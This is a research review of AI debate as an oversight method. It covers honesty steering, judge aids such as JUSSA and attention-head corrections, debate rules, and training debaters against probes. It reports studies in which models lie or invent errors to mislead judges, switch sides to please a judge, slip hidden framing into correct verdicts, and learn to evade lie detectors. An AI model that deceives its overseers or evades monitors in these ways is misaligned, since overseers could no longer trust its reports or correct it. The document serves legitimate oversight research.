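Some debaters resist their assigned side even without steering. In *Arguing for the Truth?*, Mester had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro debate questions from two standard tests, and the models sometimes challenged their assigned positions in favour of ethics or scientific accuracy. A similar problem is that two debaters might drift towards the same position and express it in different words, because developers train models to be truthful. To prevent this, Carro and colleagues (2026) told each debater to keep its arguments consistent with the general view behind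 its assigned answer.

A concession seems helpful when the conceding side is wrong. But a debater steered towards honesty would concede when it *believes* its answer is false, and it may be mistaken. Suppose both debaters are copies of one model, and that the one defending the answer the model disbelieves concedes in a share c of debates. If the model's belief is right in a share q of cases, the judge accepts every concession, and accuracy in the remaining debates is p, then

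accuracy = cq + (1 − c)p

With p at 73%, as in the fair debates above, this gives:

| How often the model's belief is right | No concessions | Concedes half the time | Always concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 82% | 90% |
| 60% | 73% | 67% | 60% |

If a debater always concedes when it believes its side is wrong, the judge is right exactly as often as the model. Developers could get the same result by steering the model towards honesty and asking it the question. The two copies also share the same mistakes, so neither argues for the correct answer when the model is wrong, which is when the judge most needs to hear the other side. And if the steering fails on a model that hides what it believes, a concession could be part of the deception.

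There is some evidence that a debate needs two sides with a reason to keep arguing. Kenton and colleagues briefly report that early versions of their debate training that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse.

Honesty steering fits better with formats that let debaters agree, such as the one Elasky and colleagues used. Even in these formats, steering might make a critic too agreeable. Most of the critics' mistakes in that study were endorsements of wrong solutions, and a critic more willing to concede would probably make this mistake more often.

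### Are debaters less persuasive when they disbelieve their side?

If debaters already argue less persuasively for answers they think are false, there is less need to steer them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether debaters do this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They asked four models for their views, rephrased the questions, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then argued both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

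All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The researchers see this as support for debate's founding premise, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. When both sides spoke simultaneously, it chose the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were debating or which side they took. Models trained on similar text are likely to have similar views, so a debater arguing for its own belief was often telling the judge something it already believed. Since the questions had no agreed answers, the study also couldn't measure whether persuasive debaters led the judge to the truth.

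When the study had GPT-5 compare individual arguments without knowing what the models believed, however, GPT-5 usually rated a model's arguments against its own belief as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Polished arguments therefore did not necessarily win. Models may work harder on an argument to compensate for a position they find hard to defend. Steering that removed this effort, or the extra attention to the opponent, would make the wrong side easier to beat, but it would also leave the correct side less thoroughly tested.

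Letting models choose a side doesn't guarantee that they choose the one they believe. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose views opposed the models' own, the models often switched to the side the judge was likely to favour. They rarely switched sides without such a description.

### Should debate depend on fair debaters?

One argument for suppression is that the human judge is the weakest participant in a debate. The judge has limited time, may not notice a straw man, and can be misled by an argument's length or tone. If debaters present the evidence fairly, the judge can spend that time evaluating it. Rules such as word limits also help, but they restrict good arguments, and Kenton and colleagues call for less restrictive methods. Steering could in principle remove a straw man while leaving the debater free to explain itself at length.

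The opposing view is that debate should work without anyone having to trust the debaters, because competition gives each one an incentive to expose the other, whatever its goals. If the verdict is reliable only because a steering vector keeps the debaters fair, the overseers need to know that the vector works on these models, in this debate, and after further training. They would need that assurance most for a capable model that may be trying to deceive them, but that is where the evidence is weakest. Developers who could make such a model argue fairly might also be able to make it answer honestly without a debate.

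That last objection is too strong. It may be easier to make a model describe its opponent's position accurately than to make it honest about a hard question, because the opponent's words are in the transcript. A fair debate might also correct a model that is sincerely wrong, which honesty steering would not do.

Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that competition can work without trustworthy debaters. They told the solver to give wrong answers, and sometimes also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. Early in training the solver obeyed, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned needing to give a wrong answer. Later it ignored the instruction, because solving the problem correctly made it easier to win. Its peak accuracy was about the same as with ordinary instructions.

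The critic's behaviour was less reassuring. With the weakened judge, a critic told to mislead invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge accepted its claims. The solver still improved, but the verdicts were less reliable. The researchers also describe misleading instructions as a fairly mild test, since a model with goals of its own might not abandon those goals so easily.

Suppression might also hide useful information. When a debater lies and its opponent exposes the lie, the overseers learn something about the model that they would not learn from a steered transcript. This is a reason to record what the debaters write without steering, even if the judge reads only the steered version.

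A reasonable compromise is to use steering without counting on it to improve accuracy. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time in ordinary debates and 78% of the time with steering. If a model might evade the steering, developers should assume the judge will be right 70% of the time, or less if the model argues more deceptively than the ones they tested. They could also run each debate with and without steering and review any case where the verdict changes.

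### Correct verdicts leave framing free

So far the measure of success has been whether the judge picks the right side. But a judge can do that and still come away misled. Holland and colleagues study this with a framework they call *strategic interactive oversight*, which treats a debate as both a channel of communication and a way to reach a verdict.

In their framework, a debater has two objectives. The task objective, Φ, is what the debate rewards, usually winning. The latent objective, Ψ, is some other effect that the debater's messages have on the judge. The debater looks for a strategy that makes

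Φ + λΨ

as large as possible on average, while keeping its average Φ at or above a threshold γ. The number λ is how much it cares about the latent objective. Holland and colleagues call this *task-admissible latent optimisation*, because the debater pursues its other aim only in ways that still let it succeed at the task.

Their example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Suppose the bridge is unsafe, and the debater arguing this could win by describing rust, overloading or a design fault. It could choose rust to get the judge to blame the maintenance crew. Every statement would be true and the verdict correct, but the debater would have influenced what the judge believes about the cause. The debate rewards all winning arguments equally, so the debater is free to choose among them.

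Suppressing the three kinds of unfair argument would not stop this. The debater hasn't misrepresented its opponent or exaggerated anything. Under the narrower rule for selective evidence, an omission is unfair only if the missing fact undermines the one presented. Leaving out the design fault is therefore allowed, because the fault does not make the rust less dangerous. A labeller who judges fairness on the question in dispute would label the whole speech fair.

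Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for a formal protocol. Debater A works through a long computation, reporting at each step the probability that the next bit is 1. Debater B can challenge any report, and a verifier then checks that step. A also knows a hidden fact Q, which is either +1 or −1, and shifts every report slightly according to its value:

reported probability = honest estimate + ΔQ

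B expects small differences because both debaters estimate the probabilities from random samples. K measures how much small errors in individual steps can change the final answer, and d is 150K, rounded up. If Δ is below 1/(16d), A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the honest computation would give.

Meanwhile, the transcript reveals more and more about Q. The amount, in bits, grows at least in proportion to

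h × min(1, Δ²T)

where T is the number of steps and h is how uncertain the verifier was about Q to begin with. When K is 1, d is 150 and Δ has to stay below 1/2,400. At that limit, Δ²T reaches 1 only after 2,400², or about 5.8 million steps. The theorem is therefore a proof that tiny biases can add up unnoticed, not an estimate of how much a six-turn debate reveals. In ordinary language, a debater has far more freedom than a shift of 1/2,400 in a probability, and it might need only one well-chosen example.

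The proposed mitigation lets B challenge a pattern of reports as well as a single report. B can object if A's reports over the last W steps have drifted in one direction, and the verifier then checks their average error. An honest A still wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true, while an A that shifts its reports by at least 1/(d√W) wins at most 1 time in 150. Without this check, A could safely shift its reports by less than 1/(16d). The new limit is the same when W = 256, so catching smaller shifts requires a longer window and more work for the verifier. The guarantee also covers only steady drift, and a debater might convey the same information in another pattern.

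For debates in ordinary language, the equivalent test would be whether a debater's choices of evidence consistently favour some conclusion outside the question being debated. That test would require a standard for neutral selection of evidence, which the formal protocol gets from the true probabilities.

### Arguments that nobody can refute in time

Some failures don't depend on how the debaters express themselves. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes questions where the correct side has more to prove. If a claim is true only when ten separate facts are all true, the honest debater has to establish all ten, while the other debater only has to avoid helping. If each debater gets five turns and can establish one fact per turn, the honest side runs out of turns. A misleading argument that takes a long rebuttal can have the same effect, because the judge may lose patience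 and go with a first impression.

A related problem is the *obfuscated argument*, a false argument that is easy for one debater to produce but takes its opponent far more work to refute. The opponent may know that something is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it.

Suppose the claim is false, so at most 49 papers support it. If a debater says that 66 do, at least 17 of them must be wrong, and an opponent who checks ten at random has about a 96% chance of finding one. But if the debater says that 50 do, perhaps only one is wrong, and ten checks have a 20% chance of finding it. The opponent may have to check all 50 to find it. Even if the debater makes this argument politely, represents its opponent accurately and provides the full list of papers, the judge will be no better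 able to tell that the argument is false.

Theorists have tried to solve this by changing the rules of debate. In *prover-estimator debate*, one debater breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. This avoids obfuscated arguments when small errors in those claims don't overturn the conclusion. But it guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and the opponent's winning strategy may depend on exactly how the first debater lies.

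Li and colleagues' newer protocol guarantees that, on each question, honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. The second debater can either dispute one of the smaller claims or show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case the first debater loses. The 50-paper argument would fail this test.

The number of runs the protocol needs depends on a measure of sensitivity, ρ, which is 4 when the debater says that two-thirds of the papers support the claim. Each random choice then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of landing on a false claim. If the debate continues through five levels of smaller claims, the chance of landing on a false claim at every level is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so the protocol needs several thousand runs to catch a lie reliably. Checking every branch would require examining 99⁵ claims, or about 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues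 prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better without assuming more about how human judgment works.

These proofs treat the human judge as an oracle that gives the same answer to a question however the debaters phrase it. Real judges' answers depend on the phrasing, and debaters exploit this when they argue unfairly. Steering might help a judge answer the final small question correctly, but it would not help the debaters find that question among billions of others.

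## Is it better to act on the judge, the rules or the training?

Debate rules are probably the best place to start, because developers can apply them to any model, even one whose activations they cannot read. Showing the judge a more honest version of a speech has produced promising results, but so far only outside debates. Training against a detector could make debaters argue fairly without further intervention, or teach them to escape detection. All three could replace or supplement steering the debater, which requires access to its activations and can make it drop useful arguments.

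### Giving the judge a more honest version

Steering can help a judge without changing the speech under assessment. Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, introduced a method called JUSSA, short for Judge Using Safety-Steered Alternatives. A judge who reads one response has no way of knowing how honest that response could have been, so JUSSA supplies a second version from the same model. It has four steps:

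1. The model answers one question twice, first with a direct prompt and then with a prompt that encourages manipulation. The direct answer serves as the honest example.
2. The researchers search for a steering vector v that makes the honest answer as likely as possible even after the manipulative prompt.
3. For each response under assessment, the model answers the same prompt again with v added at a middle layer.
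4. The judge reads both versions and scores each for manipulation from 0 to 10. Only the original's score counts.

The search in the second step minimises

loss(v) = −Σ ln P(next token of the honest answer | earlier tokens, manipulative prompt, v)

In one example, a user asks whether a "growth mindset" is the key to professional success. The manipulative response cites an invented survey in which 92% of experts call this mindset crucial. The judge gave this response 2 out of 10 for manipulation when reading it alone, and 7 when reading it alongside the steered version, which says that no single factor guarantees success.

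The main test used 360 pairs of direct and manipulative responses from Gemma-2-2B. A separate test of sycophancy used 300 pairs of comments on poems, where the user either asked for objectivity or said they liked the poem. The table shows how well two judges separated the more dishonest responses from the others.

| Judge and type of dishonesty | AUROC, response alone | AUROC, with steered version |
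|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, manipulation | 0.846 | 0.911 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, manipulation | 0.813 | 0.730 |
| GPT-4.1, sycophancy | 0.957 | 0.907 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, sycophancy | 0.709 | 0.848 |

JUSSA helped when the judge had room to improve and could use the comparison. On manipulation, GPT-4.1 had misranked 65 pairs when it read the responses alone, and nearly all the gain came from those pairs. Some of that gain would probably have appeared on any second attempt, because the researchers selected pairs the judge had already misranked. On sycophancy, GPT-4.1 had misranked only 14 pairs, and the comparison text made it worse at the rest.

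The manipulation test covered nine tactics in three groups: skewed presentation, misleading claims and emotional pressure. Average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.946 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.859 to 0.929 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Detection improved most for misleading claims, especially false credentials. Among the emotional tactics, invented scarcity had the largest relative gain. Skewed presentation includes cherry picking and strategic omission, so JUSSA comes closer to testing selective evidence than most steering experiments do, though it did not test straw man arguments.

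These results probably overstate the method's performance slightly. Eshuijs and colleagues dropped four of their original 13 tactics, partly because some of the manipulation was too subtle to detect. A poor reference also seems able to mislead a judge. When they gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary second answer instead of a steered one, its AUROC on manipulation was 0.778, down from 0.846 when it had no second answer. This weakens their argument that failed steering does no harm because the steered text is only a reference.

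Simply asking the model for an honest answer produced a better reference, with an AUROC of 0.876. That is nearly half of the gain from steering, and it requires no access to activations:

(0.876 − 0.846) / (0.911 − 0.846) ≈ 0.46

In a debate, JUSSA could reveal an omission to a judge who has not seen the evidence. The prosecutor in the warehouse case has read the whole file, so a steered version of its speech might mention that the defendant had reported the pass missing. But the steered version might also concede the case. The judge would then learn what the debater believes but not whether it argued fairly. Researchers would need to find out whether steered debaters still defend their assigned side.

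### Changing how a model judge responds to persuasion

If the judge is a model, researchers can look inside it for the effect of persuasion. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) did this in four families of open models, focusing on *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another.

Each model answered four-option multiple-choice questions. The prompt contained either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a wrong option. The researchers then ran the persuasive prompt again, but replaced the output of one component with its output from the neutral prompt. If the model became more confident in the right answer, that component had carried some of the effect of persuasion.

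Most components made almost no difference. In Llama-3, a single head in layer 17 had the strongest effect. Restoring its neutral output raised the probability of the right answer by about 47 percentage points. Restoring only its attention, meaning how much information it takes from each token, accounted for 42 of those points. The head seems to copy whichever option it attends to, without evaluating any evidence. Earlier heads respond to keywords in the persuasive passage, such as the name of the wrong answer, and redirect the layer 17 head's attention.

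Sun and colleagues then trained a small correction. A head decides how much attention a token receives partly from a list of numbers called a key, which it computes by multiplying the token's activation h by a matrix W. The correction changes the key to

Wh + B(Aᵀh)

where Aᵀ reads two features from h and B converts them into an adjustment. Accuracy under persuasion rose by 12 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. When there was no persuasion, the models kept at least 95% of the correct answers they had given before. Reversing the sign of the correction lowered accuracy under persuasion by 31 to 42 points, so someone who could edit the judge could also use the method to sabotage it.

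The results were less encouraging on a second task, in which the models chose the best of four web documents, one of which contained an added instruction to favour it. The correction reduced how often they chose that document by 29 to 47 percentage points, but it also changed 18% to 32% of their choices when no document contained such an instruction.

The more basic problem for debate is that the persuasive passages in the question-answering test always argued for a wrong answer, so a model could do well by discounting whatever option a passage supported. A debate judge has to change its verdict when the argument is good, and a correction that made it ignore both debaters would defeat the purpose of the debate. A fair test would include sound arguments for the right answer and measure whether the judge still accepts them.

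A single correction may also not cover every kind of pressure. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found early attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion to the point where the model picks its answer. Switching off a small set of them in Llama-3.1-8B removed most of the model's agreement with wrong opinions and hardly affected its accuracy otherwise. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads were responsible. Straw men and emotional framing might also act through different heads. None of these interventions can be used on a human judge.

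### Should the judge see probe warnings?

A simpler aid would be to run a probe on the debater's activations and warn the judge when a speech looks unfair. This would work for human judges as well as models, and it would leave the speech intact. But the judge may treat the warning as a verdict.

A warning is about a tactic, and a side can argue unfairly for the right answer. Take the detector from the earlier example, which catches 80% of unfair turns and wrongly flags 10% of fair ones. Suppose the wrong side argues unfairly in 12% of its turns and the correct side in 8%. The detector then flags

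wrong side: 0.12 × 0.8 + 0.88 × 0.1 = 18.4% of turns

correct side: 0.08 × 0.8 + 0.92 × 0.1 = 15.6% of turns

If both sides speak equally often, only 54% of the warnings fall on the side arguing for the wrong answer, since 18.4 / (18.4 + 15.6) ≈ 0.54. A judge who would otherwise be right 73% of the time would become much less accurate by simply voting against the side with the warning.

Some model judges already defer to a critic. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, for example, the gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking the evidence. A judge might defer even more to a probe warning, because it cannot inspect the activations behind the warning.

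The best safeguard is probably a warning the judge can check. The system could show the flagged sentence beside the opponent's actual words and let the judge decide whether they match, instead of displaying "unfair argument: 92%". This would work for straw man arguments. A warning about selective evidence would have to identify the missing fact, which an ordinary probe does not do. An experiment should include deliberately false warnings to measure how often judges notice them.

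### Which rules expose which unfair arguments?

**Verified quotations.** Some debate experiments already use a program to check quotations against the source text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and Google DeepMind's *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the judge could not read the source article. The program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the article word for word, and the judge was told to distrust any other quotation.

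The same check could compare quotations with the opponent's speeches, which would expose the invented quotations that the critic learned to use in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates. But it would miss "The defence wants you to ignore all camera evidence", which distorts the defence's position without quoting it. It would also accept a selective quotation, because the door system did record the pass.

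*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) measures how often arguments with accurate quotations can mislead a judge. Models had to decide whether a video promoted a scam. For each of 1,324 test videos, GPT-5.5 wrote arguments for the wrong answer that emphasised some of the evidence but invented none, and a program checked the quotations. The researchers used the argument that best misled a small model, then counted how often it changed other judges' answers from right to wrong. The judges had the video's text and twelve of its frames throughout.

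| Judge | Misled by one side alone | Misled after both sides and rebuttals |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V (9B) | 57.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| GLM-4.1V after training on debates | 4.4% | 0.2% |

Hearing the other side helped six of the eight untrained judges, and it greatly helped the one most easily misled. Training the judge on debates of this kind also helped. Training it on the same videos without debates protected it less, with rates of 12.2% and 2.3%. The strongest models were already hard to mislead, at least when they could see the evidence themselves. All the arguments went through the citation check, so the experiment does not show how much the check contributed.

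A rule against straw men would require each debater to state its opponent's point before answering it. The prosecutor would have to begin with something like "The defence says that the camera's clock may be ten minutes out." If it then argued against ignoring all cameras, the judge could see that it had changed the subject. The closest existing rule is in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), which requires debaters to quote every disagreement and address it directly.

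No experiment seems to have tested whether this rule reduces straw men. A stricter version would let the opponent accept or correct the restatement before the debate continues. Even then, a debater could accurately restate its opponent's weakest argument and ignore the others. The 2025 rules address this by treating an unanswered argument as conceded, but that might reward debaters for making more arguments than anyone can answer.

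Selective evidence works best when nobody else knows what is missing. Judges who cannot see the source text, like those in Michael and colleagues' experiments, depend almost entirely on the debaters for information. If both debaters have the whole file and may introduce facts in rebuttal, the defence can point out that the pass was missing. Giving the judge the file too adds another check, but only if the judge has time to read it.

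Previous experiments have varied the judge's access more than the debaters'. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage over consultancy tends to shrink when the judge can see the source text, which suggests that debate helps partly by finding evidence for the judge. Researchers have yet to measure the effect of letting an opponent supply omitted facts, but they could do so by running the same debates with and without a ban on new evidence in rebuttals.

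**Cross-examination** is another way to bring out an omission. The defence could ask, "Had the defendant reported the pass missing?", and the prosecutor would have to admit it, refuse to answer or lie. An admission or a refusal would help the judge, and existing detectors are better at catching lies than omissions. Questions could also expose emotional framing, which the other three rules do little about. For instance, the defence could ask what the guard's injuries have to do with the clock.

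The evidence for questioning is mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 and could question the debaters between rounds. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%, but these figures reflect the whole format, not questioning alone. Elasky and colleagues found no significant benefit from judges' questions in a preliminary test. Rebuttals also made little difference. In the pairs where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases.

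Those judges had no hidden facts to ask about, so cross-examination might matter more in a case like the warehouse burglary. Even then, a debater could choose which true and relevant facts to present, a freedom that Holland and colleagues analyse in their formal protocol.

### Should developers train debaters against a detector?

If a debater learned to argue fairly, developers wouldn't need to steer it during the debate or warn the judge. They might therefore lower a debater's reward during training when a straw-man probe flags its speech. The closest evidence comes from lie detectors.

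At the research organisation FAR.AI, Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained small Llama models to answer questions about facts in their prompts. Simulated raters preferred lies to the truth unless a probe exposed the lie. An undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share c of lies, a model that lies without knowing which lies will be caught earns on average

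2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c

When c is above one third, this is less than the 1 point for telling the truth. With a detector that catches 65% of lies, blind lying earns only 0.05 points, so honesty should win easily.

Training with a lie detector did not always make models honest. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the study, models that learned by trying out their own answers lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught 60–70% of lies. They must have learned to tell the lies it missed. Models became mostly honest when the detector caught nearly all lies, or when training kept them close to an honest starting model. They also lied less when they learned from a fixed set of examples. FAR.AI recommends using only detectors that catch more than 90% of lies.

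A follow-up, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), used a more natural temptation, programming tasks in which a model could cheat on the tests. It again found that some models stayed honest while others learned to escape the detector. It also found that a model's activations can drift during training until the detector stops working, even if developers never use the detector as a reward. A probe for straw men could therefore become unreliable just because a debater was trained to win.

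*Features as Rewards*, a 2026 paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a more hopeful result. It used probes to reward Gemma-3-12B for avoiding and correcting false factual claims. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained could raise its score only by changing what it wrote. False claims fell by 58%, and the probes still worked afterwards. About 10 points of that reduction came from the model making fewer false claims to begin with, and most of the rest came from corrections it inserted as it wrote.

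Debate looks more like FAR.AI's experiments than Goodfire's. Goodfire's model lost no other reward by avoiding a false claim about history, but a debater that gives up a convincing straw man may lose the debate. Debaters in training also try out many of their own arguments, which was the riskier condition in the lie-detector study. No one has yet shown that a straw-man probe can catch 90% of cases with few false alarms.

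A debater trained against a weak probe might replace the exaggerations the probe recognises with omissions or attacks on its opponent's weakest argument. It might also stop making blunt but fair rebuttals if the probe often mistakes them for straw men. In either case, the probe's score would improve without the debates becoming fairer, so developers would need to check the results using human labels on a sample of transcripts and a second detector that is not used in training.

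Probe warnings carry the same risk if the judge's verdicts serve as training rewards. Cundy and Gleave note that giving raters a deception alarm amounts to training with the detector, because the alarm changes which answers the raters reward. Developers could avoid this by showing warnings only in debates they do not use for training.

### Four places to act

The four approaches can work together. For example, rules on quotation and shared evidence could apply to every debate, and developers could reserve probes for checking transcripts afterwards.

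| Where to act | Access required | Vices covered | Evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debater (steering) | The debater's activations while it writes | Lies, and perhaps straw men that misstate the opponent's words | Fewer lies under pressure; weak results on straw men; no test of verdicts in live debates | Loses useful arguments or other abilities |
| Judge | The debater's activations for JUSSA and warnings; the judge's weights for corrections to attention heads | Selective evidence and emotional pressure with JUSSA; potentially straw men with warnings | JUSSA helped capable judges on single responses; corrections worked on multiple-choice questions; warnings untested | The judge trusts a poor reference or a false alarm, or stops responding to good arguments |
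| Rules | None inside the models; a program to check quotations, and evidence that both debaters can read | Straw men and selective evidence; emotional framing only through questioning | Hearing both sides usually protected judges from selective arguments; mixed results for rebuttals and questions; restatement untested | Accurate quotations and true facts can still mislead |
| Training | The debater's weights and a reliable detector | Whatever the detector recognises | Both honesty and evasion with lie detectors; fewer false claims with Goodfire's probes; no test on straw men | The debater learns to escape the detector |
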